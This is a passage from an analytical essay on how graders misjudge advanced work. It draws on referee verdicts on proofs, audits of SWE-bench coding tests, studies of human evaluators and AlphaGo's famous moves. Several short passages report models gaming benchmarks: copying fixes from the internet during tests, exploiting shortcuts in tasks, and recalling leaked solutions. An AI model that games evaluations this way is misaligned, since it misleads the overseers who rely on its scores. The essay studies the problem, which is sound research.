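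In that round, referees passed ProofCouncil's answers to nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra's answers to seven. They gave about a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average marks for exposition, so they again passed correct proofs that they found badly written. But since ProofCouncil was right about nine times out of ten, its score would be too high only if referees were more than nine times as likely to pass a wrong proof as to fail a correct one.

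False acceptance is better documented here than false rejection. The withdrawn manuscripts are clear examples, and the invented theorem and misquoted result in the June solutions show how a less expert reader could accept a flawed proof. No human referee is confirmed to have failed a correct proof because it looked strange, and referees passed several strange proofs. But First Proof uses the referees' verdicts as its standard of truth, so their rates of false acceptance and false rejection are unknown. To measure them, a second panel would have to referee the same proofs without seeing the first panel's verdicts, and spend as much time on the failures as on the passes.

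## Coding tests that fail correct programs

The First Proof referees could work out what an undefined word had to mean and pass the proof anyway. Software tests don't allow that kind of judgment. Because the tests are also fixed, coding benchmarks show what happens when models improve and their grader doesn't.

The best known of these coding tests, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It never sees the tests used to check its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of these tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes after the developers' fix, so passing it indicates that the model solved the problem. The second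 set passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the model's changes didn't break anything else. The model has to pass every test in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to recognise every valid one. In one task, the bug report describes a setting called "copy" that has no effect. The tests require a warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

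OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and discarded any task in which even one reviewer saw a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 that OpenAI kept make up SWE-bench Verified, which later became a standard measure of progress.

### Tests for things the task never mentioned

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that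 the task didn't specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't request, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in a program that state what kind of data a variable holds. If "a" was marked as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". There are many ways to do this. The developers put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name before it checks anything. If a model gives its function another name, or doesn't write a separate function, the import fails, the tests in that file never run, and the model fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

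A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too broad. The developers fixed three reported bugs at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fix that bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

The tests reject ordinary work because it differs from one particular solution. A human programmer with the same instructions would fail for the same reasons, and any Python developer could see that the rejected fix works, so neither rejection is caused by the model being ahead of its grader.

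### The replacement had faults in both directions

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. When its maker, Scale Labs, published the first results, GPT-5 led with 23.3%. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes to Claude Fable 5.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. As it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

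Some of the tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space but whose hidden test expected two. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents reported this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4%.

The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned about thin tests the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. Its author had audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude, and often found tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer, because the benchmark copied them from before the project's developers fixed a bug that made "is not one of" behave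 exactly like "is one of".

### Why flawed tasks take over the failures

Suppose the 82 flawed tasks in Verified reject every correct fix, the other 418 are graded perfectly, and each model is equally good at both kinds of task. The false rejection rate is then 82/500, or 16.4%, for every model.

| True success rate | Measured score | Bias | Share of failures that are false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
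| 30% | 25% | −5 points | 7% |
| 60% | 50% | −10 points | 20% |
| 90% | 75% | −15 points | 60% |
| 100% | 84% | −16 points | 100% |

A weak model fails mostly because its fixes don't work, so few people would think to blame the tests. A strong model has few real failures left, so most of its failures are false rejections from flawed tasks. This shift happens even though the false rejection rate stays at 16.4% and no model has written anything unfamiliar.

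CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, had similar problems. When models neared a perfect score, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) found errors in 15 of its tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. Weaker models had rarely got far enough to run into either.

The clearest test is to repair the tasks and see whether the failures disappear. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of Pro's tasks and discarded another 89. Many repairs changed only the grading software, but 119 dealt mainly with requirements that the instructions had left out. Eighteen of the tasks with repaired instructions had not been solved by any tested system before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks in the new version.

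That 99.4% is not quite a true success rate, because the rewritten instructions contain more information than the old ones, the models may have memorised some of the original fixes, and some tests that check too little probably remain. But so few failures would be hard to explain if the earlier failures had mostly come from a lack of ability.

In one group of failures, doing more of the job did make rejection more likely. Some tasks required changes to a sample configuration file, and the old grading software tried to edit the same file before running its tests. If the model had already updated the file, the two edits conflicted and the model failed. Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 failed a total of 44 runs this way. A less thorough model that left the file alone would presumably have avoided the conflict, so on these tasks the false rejection rate itself could rise with ability.

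### An audit of failures can find only false rejections

OpenAI chose the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed because a model kept failing them. Reviewers could therefore find correct fixes that the tests had rejected, but not wrong fixes that the tests had accepted, so their findings don't establish that the benchmark underestimates models overall.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. In one task, a password has to be converted to text before another program can use it. The original tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. Across the 30 leading systems, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests (19.8%), and the top system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

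These two audits put a rough limit on the bias. If the stronger tests are right, 62.2% of the top system's fixes were correct and accepted. If the system also wrote correct fixes for all 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit, and the original tests rejected every one, those fixes would add 16.4 points. Its true success rate would then be 78.6%, almost exactly its original score. Under this generous assumption, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected fixes cancel out. If the tests rejected fewer correct fixes than that, Verified overestimated the system.

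The limit isn't firm, because the tests for tasks outside OpenAI's 138 may also reject correct fixes, and so may the new tests. Yu and colleagues tried to loosen tests tied too closely to the developers' own solution. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that additional tests can expose missed faults and also reject valid alternatives. Still, false acceptance on Verified, which OpenAI's audit could not have found, looks about as large as false rejection.

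*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) applied the stronger tests to a later list of 30 leading systems. Depending on the system, 10.8% to 23.2% of the solutions that had passed failed the stronger tests. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart, so these errors were large enough to obscure the ranking.

Project maintainers are also harder to satisfy than the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human fixes that their projects had accepted. Some objections were about style, so the tests did not wrongly accept all of these fixes.

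METR also had maintainers review 31 failed fixes covering 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one task. OpenAI's much higher figure of 59.4% comes from tasks it selected that a strong model had failed repeatedly. METR's models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and more of their failures were probably caused by faulty code.

If false rejection were becoming the main error as models improved, the tests' overestimate should have shrunk. METR instead found some signs that it was growing by about 10 points a year. This trend largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

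### Passing tasks that should be nearly impossible

Models can also pass a flawed task if its solution was in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a setting called `edit_only` that the task didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django, the project the task came from, had added such a setting around version 4.1. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

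When a model recalls a leaked fix that works, the tests correctly pass it, but the score no longer indicates how well the model would do on code it hasn't seen. Memory is especially useful on flawed tasks, where it supplies the name or setting that the instructions leave out. Leaked solutions therefore hide false rejections as well as inflating the score.

On Pro, some models looked up the solutions during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied fixes from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still passed only 237 of those once they blocked its internet access. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that such shortcuts became much more common over several generations of models and then much rarer in the newest ones.

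Models with the top scores must have passed many broken tasks. Claude Fable 5's 80.3% on Pro is about 587 tasks, but OpenAI's two reviews left only 531 or 482 sound ones, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Thin tests explain at most about 30 of these by the agents' count, or 69 by the engineers', which leaves at least 26 or 36 with some other fault. Fable 5 may have passed those by remembering or copying the expected details, or by guessing them from the surrounding code. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives its score on Verified as 95.0%, which means it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks there.

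So the 84% ceiling in the table above did not hold. The table assumes that a flawed task rejects every correct fix, whichever model wrote it, but strong models evidently passed some of the flawed tasks.

Error rates measured on Pro itself have the same problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an estimate by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, that Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve used only 30 tasks and had a language model judge which solutions were correct. If these are false acceptance and false rejection rates, the crossing point is about 26%. GPT-5's early score would then have been nearly unbiased, and the benchmark would have underestimated every much better model. But a perfect model would score only 76%, and Fable 5 scored higher. Either the estimate is wrong or the tests had different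 error rates on Fable 5's solutions.

### Strong models as auditors

OpenAI observes that the flaws in benchmarks are also "easier to detect now", so benchmarks may not become less trustworthy as models improve. Its agents ran tests, read the surrounding code and compared failed attempts, work that had been too expensive to do by hand for hundreds of tasks. When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs 74% of the time.

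Strong models' failures help identify faulty tests, even when nobody has asked the models to audit anything. Dan and colleagues first had a model compare each task's instructions with its tests, and a human auditor reviewed the results. They then ran strong models on every task and examined the failures, which exposed 39 suspicious tasks that the comparison had missed. In one, the instructions told the model to fall back on a folder's name, so two set-ups reported "Sample.app", while the hidden test expected "Sample". A capable model that follows these instructions fails the test, which reveals a mismatch that is otherwise easy to overlook.

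People still had to settle each case. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks and decided that the model's complaint was wrong in 45 of them. When they rewrote a task's instructions, another engineer who had never seen the original solved the task from the new text to confirm that it contained enough information. This process depends on professionals being able to read a disputed fix and tell whether it works, which they could do here because the models' solutions were ordinary code.

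False rejection is hard to discover in Manheim's medical cases, but on these benchmarks it is often easier to discover than false acceptance. Developers have good reason to investigate why their best model failed a task, and much less reason to question a pass. Insufficient tests, which let wrong programs pass, are also harder to repair because someone has to write new ones. Dan and colleagues' engineers identified 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests and discarded all but one.

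## People judging experts and ideas beyond their own knowledge

The engineers who repaired the coding benchmarks could tell whether a disputed program worked, but a patient choosing between two doctors often can't tell which is better. The paper *Pseudoexpertise* traces this problem back to Plato, who wrote that only a real doctor can unmask a fake one. Plato worried that people would accept a fraud. The psychologist David Dunning has studied a related failure, in which people don't recognise someone who knows much more than they do.

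In *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), Dunning describes the problem of the "flawed evaluator". He argues that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they miss other people's errors and "fail to recognize genius in other people and superior ideas". An answer better than their own looks like a mistake to people who can only compare it with what they already believe.

Suppose a grader takes a 20-question test and gets the 12 easy questions right and the 8 hard ones wrong. She then marks other people's papers against her own answers. When she and a candidate both get a hard question wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time.

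| Candidate's true score | Mark the grader gives | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (all on easy questions) | 10 | +4 |
| 12 (the same 12 as the grader) | 16 | +4 |
| 16 | 14 | −2 |
| 20 | 12 | −8 |

She correctly ranks the weakest candidate last, because he gets easy questions wrong. But she ranks the perfect paper third, because she marks its correct answers to the hard questions wrong. This example illustrates the two-part argument, but it depends on her trusting her own answers completely, which most people don't do.

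According to Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say*, Dunning's experiments found the same asymmetry, with people readily and accurately agreeing on the worst performers but failing to recognise the best. Dunning and his colleague Cone call this the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it is evidence that the asymmetry exists but not of its size. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) applies the idea to teams, where colleagues may see the best member's decisions as mistakes. The paper cites Dunning for this, and its own data are about how students rate themselves.

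People can also fail to recognise the best without marking them down. Live Science describes a simulated election by the sociologist Mato Nagel, who assumed that voters can't see when a candidate's leadership skills are better than their own. To these voters, an outstanding candidate looks about as good as they are. The winners were always only slightly better than average. A grader like that would give a steadily improving AI model scores that level off, while the grader in the table would give it scores that fall.

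### Students marking each other's grammar

*Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) includes the best-documented experiment on judging others. The researchers gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test of standard written English. A few weeks later they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, and asked each to grade five classmates' tests. The scores on these five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole class, and the students knew this.

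The marks that the top students gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per paper and the bottom students by about 3.5. The weaker students therefore marked less accurately, but the figures don't show whether they marked too high or too low, because the researchers added up the size of the errors without their direction. The result supports the idea of a flawed evaluator more than the Cassandra quandary.

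The students' estimates of their own performance are more informative. Before marking, the bottom students thought they had done better than about 60% of their classmates, but the true figure was 10%. After reading five papers, most of which must have been better than theirs, they raised their estimate to 65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The top students raised theirs from 70% to 80%, closer to the true 89%. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) reports that when medical students watched recordings of each other interviewing patients, the best students similarly corrected their opinion of themselves but the worst did not.

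This matters for AI because graders are likely to defer to a better model only if they know it is better than they are. The weak students saw superior work and apparently didn't recognize it as superior. If graders of AI are like them, reading a model's better answers won't be enough to make them defer.

A grader's ability can also vary a lot within one task. In another study that Dunning describes, first-year nursing students watched recordings of themselves dressing a wound and looked for moments when they might have contaminated it. They caught 92% of the glove errors their instructors saw, but only 24% of the errors with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. An average competence score for these students would be a poor guide to which errors they would miss.

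### What the statistical objections affect

Many psychologists doubt the better-known claim from the 1999 paper, that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. In its logic test, according to Scientific American, the bottom quarter got about 10 of 20 questions right and the top quarter about 17, and both groups guessed about 14. Luck affects both test scores and self-estimates, so students with extreme scores will tend to give less extreme estimates of themselves. Critics argue that this effect, called regression to the mean, combined with most people's belief that they are above average, could produce the pattern even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

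Dunning replies that correcting for unreliable test scores barely changed the result. In an interview with Powell, *David Dunning* (2024), he adds that critics tend to focus on the first two of the paper's four studies. The marking experiment was in the third, where the objection is much weaker. Kruger and Dunning compared the marks students gave other people with those people's true scores, so the comparison didn't involve self-assessment. Regression to the mean would probably have reduced the difference between the two groups of markers, because some of the bottom students had just had a bad day on the first test and knew more grammar than they had shown.

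Lack of effort is a more serious alternative explanation, because students who didn't care about the test may also have marked carelessly. Dunning and his colleagues later offered people up to $100 for accurate estimates of their own scores, and the estimates didn't improve. However, that experiment didn't involve marking anyone else. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because there were only 36 markers.

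### Evaluators far from a field were more generous

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how experts judge untested ideas, run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

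Boudreau and colleagues used the keywords that librarians assign to medical research to measure each evaluator's distance from a proposal and the proposal's novelty. The less a proposal's keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's own publications, the greater the distance. Novelty was the share of the proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A typical proposal had about 12 keywords, which make 66 pairs.

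Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, and the most distant evaluators scored the same proposal about one point higher than the closest ones. Because evaluators were assigned at random, the distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems, while everyone can see a proposal's promise. They found no sign that specialists were marking down rivals, which would probably have produced especially harsh scores for the very closest work.

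Evaluators who knew less about a topic were more generous toward work on it, as one would expect of graders who miss errors. This finding goes against a simple reading of Dunning, under which they would have rejected more of it.

The most novel proposals also got lower scores. A straight line fitted to the data drops 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal, but nearly all of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Below that level, a little more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the analysis, estimated that a typical (one standard deviation) increase in novelty lowered a proposal by about seven places in the ranking of 150. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of this penalty.

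The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for differences in length, field and the author's record. They had the necessary details for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and they had no measure of the proposals' true quality. They rule out many alternative explanations but acknowledge that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the low scores were correct.

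In the experiment, evaluators were relatively generous to ideas from outside their own field, but they marked down ideas that were new to everyone, whether or not they worked in a nearby field. If that penalty is an error, two people grading the same AI model might, by analogy, be biased in opposite directions. A general biologist might pass too much of the model's work in a specialty she doesn't know, while the leading specialist fails a real discovery by the model.

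Adding more graders doesn't necessarily help. Dunning warns in his 2015 review that a group can mislead when too few of its members can identify the best idea. If each grader independently has a 40% chance of recognising an outstanding answer, a majority of five graders will recognise it 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. Boudreau and colleagues similarly conclude that averaging more opinions can't remove a penalty that nearly all evaluators apply.

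### Journals accepted novel papers more often

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found no such penalty in *Is novel research worth doing?*, which covers 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. Two were the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and the other 47 were in the physical sciences. A manuscript counted as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together.

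The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustments for features such as the number of authors and references. Manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional combinations had a larger advantage, 19.9 points over the least conventional ones, so papers generally did best with a few unusual combinations among many conventional ones. The editors of *Cell*, however, preferred less conventional papers.

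Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. The outside reviewers, whose job is closest to a grader's, were roughly neutral overall, although those for the physical science journals slightly favoured novel papers. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. At *Cell*, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth of papers at a rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. An editor who wants an influential journal has reason to choose a surprising paper even if it is no more likely to be right.

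Missing papers could have made journals look friendlier to novelty than they are. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually measured a rejected manuscript's novelty from the version that another journal later published, so papers that were never published dropped out of the data. About half of *Cell*'s rejections are missing. If every journal rejected a very novel paper, those rejections wouldn't be counted. The researchers found that a paper's novelty was similar before and after publication, with a correlation of 0.75, but this doesn't account for papers that were never published.

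There are clear historical examples of this kind of error. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as "too removed from reality". Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that such stories are evidence that false rejection happens, but not that it is common, because people who collect them look for failed reviews.

Citations provide a rough later check on published papers. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016) summarises a study by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, who conclude that reviewers are often too cautious about novel work. They found that novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected and took longer to become highly cited. Recognition came mainly from outside the papers' own fields. But the success of novel papers also varied more, so some of the caution may have been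 sensible. Citations are also human judgments, so they can't settle whether a paper was correct.

### A proposal has no results to show

Both findings can hold because a grant panel judges a plan and a journal judges completed work. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation from *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021), a mathematical model in which reviewers have no bias against new ideas and even prefer research that changes their minds. An idea can only change their minds if they doubt it at first, and a finished paper has results that can overcome this doubt, while a proposal does not.

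Suppose reviewers think that one hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and another a 60% chance. A proposal to test the first looks like a probable waste of money. If experiments later convince the reviewers that both are 95% likely, the paper on the first hypothesis has raised their estimate by 85 percentage points and the paper on the second by only 35. The reviewers then have good reason to prefer the first paper, even though they would have refused to fund the research.

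The two studies' results may also differ for less interesting reasons. The studies measured novelty differently, and an unusual pair of journals in a reference list is a much weaker sign of a strange idea than a combination of topics nobody has studied. Researchers may also drop weak novel ideas before writing them up as papers, which would make the novel papers that reach a journal better than the novel proposals that reach a panel. Neither study can separate these explanations, but Gross and Bergstrom's model has the advantage of predicting which AI outputs are most at risk.

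A program that runs or a proof that a computer can check can overcome a grader's doubts, as a paper's results can, but a research plan or a recommended treatment usually can't. Doctors refuse to try Manheim's unusual but effective treatment, so it is judged without results, like a grant proposal. The same is true of many plans that safety reviewers assess, since nobody will carry out a plan for a weapon to see whether it works. The First Proof referees, by contrast, had complete arguments to read, and they passed several that they found strange and badly motivated.

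### How far the comparison with AI goes

The people in these studies weren't far behind those they judged. The best and worst students in the grammar experiment attended the same university. In the grant competition, the evaluators were ahead, with about ten times as many publications as the authors on average. Senior researchers who mark down a junior colleague's unusual idea are responding to the idea, not to someone more capable than they are. The result makes it plausible that experts would also mark down a superhuman model's unusual ideas, but it doesn't show that they would do so more often as the model's lead grew.

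The grant and journal studies also don't measure how often reviewers were wrong. Novel work may be false and conventional work true, and neither study independently checked correctness. Only the grammar test had an answer key, and the published comparison leaves out the direction of the errors. So we can't calculate a false rejection rate from any of this work or say where the crossing point would be. The later cases of chess and Go are better in this respect because game results provide an independent check.

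Reputation could prevent many false rejections. Boudreau and colleagues hid the authors' names, but most people who grade an AI model's work know that a model wrote it, and often which one. They may trust a system that has just won a mathematics contest. Dunning told Powell that people learn to assume that what they hear is true, and that civilisation would break down if they didn't. This tendency would lead graders to accept answers they can't assess, which is the opposite of the Cassandra quandary.

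Deferring to reputation works only if the reputation is accurate. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings poorly predicted who actually did. AI models have public test scores, which may be a better basis for trust than professional standing. But high scores on tests with answer keys might not carry over to the open-ended work that needs a grader.

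One software engineer believes that experts already underestimate AI. In a forum essay, the engineer describes experienced colleagues who use teams of AI agents skilfully but still expect human engineers to keep their jobs for at least ten years, a view the engineer once shared. The engineer compares them to a writing professor who complains at length about his best student's adverbs but says little about weaker students. As models improve, the engineer suggests, experts pay more attention to the flaws that remain, so they underrate both past and future progress.

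The essay is one person's opinion. Its main evidence is the writer's own change of mind and a comparison of how two Claude models, released less than five months apart, handled a single request. The colleagues' forecast may also be right, because whether engineers keep their jobs depends on much more than how capable the models are.

Even if the writer is right, the experts in the essay are making a different mistake from the graders in Dunning's account. They complain about real flaws and don't mark correct answers wrong, but they give a few bad answers too much weight in their overall opinion of the model. They resemble the specialists in the grant competition, who saw more faults than anyone else and gave lower scores. An expert could mark every answer correctly and still underestimate the model in this way, which would bias her forecasts but not the measured score.

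## Chess and Go moves that masters misjudged

Unlike the grant and journal studies, chess and Go offer both an independent check, because the rules decide who has won, and a large capability gap, because the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more territory wins. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals rarely played a shoulder hit that far from the edge because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side.

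Hassabis (2026), who led the AlphaGo team, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators initially thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played against itself, so its developers could estimate how likely a human was to choose any given move. Google put the chance of a human choosing move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

Opinion began to change the same day. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was puzzled by move 37 for about ten seconds, then saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. After the game, Michael Redmond, a commentator of the highest professional rank, called it beautiful and innovative, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post Kierulf (2016) published that day, listed professional conventions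 that AlphaGo had ignored. One was to save a certain probing move for much later in the game, but AlphaGo played it at move 15. Kierulf thought move 37 helped make that early move work.

Fan was a much weaker player than Redmond, but he had spent months advising AlphaGo's developers. His quick recovery suggests that knowing a system's habits can help a grader as much as skill does.

Move 37 shows that leading experts can reject a good move because it looks wrong, but not how often they do. AlphaGo made more than a hundred moves in that game, and few people remember the ones that commentators judged correctly. People also remember this move partly because AlphaGo won. If it had lost, experts might still consider the move a mistake.

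The win doesn't prove that the move was good either, since the result depended on all 211 moves. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, disagrees, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. A newer Go program, KataGo, provides a better check. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), it recommended making one other exchange first and then playing exactly the same move.

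Some of AlphaGo's moves looked bad because it maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. A commentator who expects a strong player to build a large lead will see the safer choice as weak. Later in the same game, move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake.

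The commentators often reached no verdict or underestimated AlphaGo's position. According to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Redmond still called the first game "very close" shortly before Lee resigned, while Hassabis knew that AlphaGo was winning. American Go E-Journal reports that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from the middle of the second game, when professionals couldn't tell who was ahead.

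### A celebrated move that should have failed

Lee won the fourth game with a move that experts admired even more than move 37. He was behind when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly and never recovered. Redmond called the move "really brilliant", and Gu Li, another top professional, called it divine. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

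Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo probably fails against the best reply. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum discussion from that day, a strong amateur noted that two other professionals couldn't find a way to make it work if AlphaGo answered correctly. The amateur doubted this because he didn't think Gu Li would praise a move that failed against the best reply. But when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game, KataGo still had AlphaGo comfortably ahead after the move. In Inquirer's *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'* (2019), Lee attributed his win to a "bug" in AlphaGo's response to his "tricky" play.

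Gu Li's praise was a false acceptance if a correct move is one that holds up against the best reply. The move was still an excellent practical gamble, since Lee was losing anyway and it won him the game. His win probably made Gu Li's error harder to notice, because a game's result doesn't show which moves were correct.

AlphaGo also misjudged its position, which shows that a program far better than its human graders can still miss its own mistakes. Hassabis said in a message quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate didn't collapse until move 87.

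By the fifth game, people were more willing to believe that AlphaGo's odd moves might be good. In its account of that game, Google allowed that one early move that seemed wrong might have been inventive and strong. Hassabis said AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in the game, and Redmond compared its move 48 to the error in game four. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong to trust this one.

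### World champions and AlphaZero's puzzles

A few famous moves can't show how often masters misjudge moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report the nearest thing to a systematic test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. The researchers looked for ideas in its play that human games lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

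To find the ideas, they compared the plan AlphaZero chose in a position with worse plans it had considered. Let z⁺ be the activity inside its neural network at one step of the chosen plan, and z⁻ the activity at the same step of a worse plan. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v represents something that the chosen plan consistently has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They kept a v only if positions illustrating it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games.

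Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

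All four players improved, although their scores fell on two of the 13 concepts and stayed the same on three. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the first may simply have prompted the players to look for odd moves.

The scores before instruction are more relevant to grading. If the four grandmasters had marked AlphaZero's move wrong whenever it differed from their own choice, like the grader in the model by Chen and colleagues, they would together have rejected 39 of its 52 moves, a false rejection rate of 75%.

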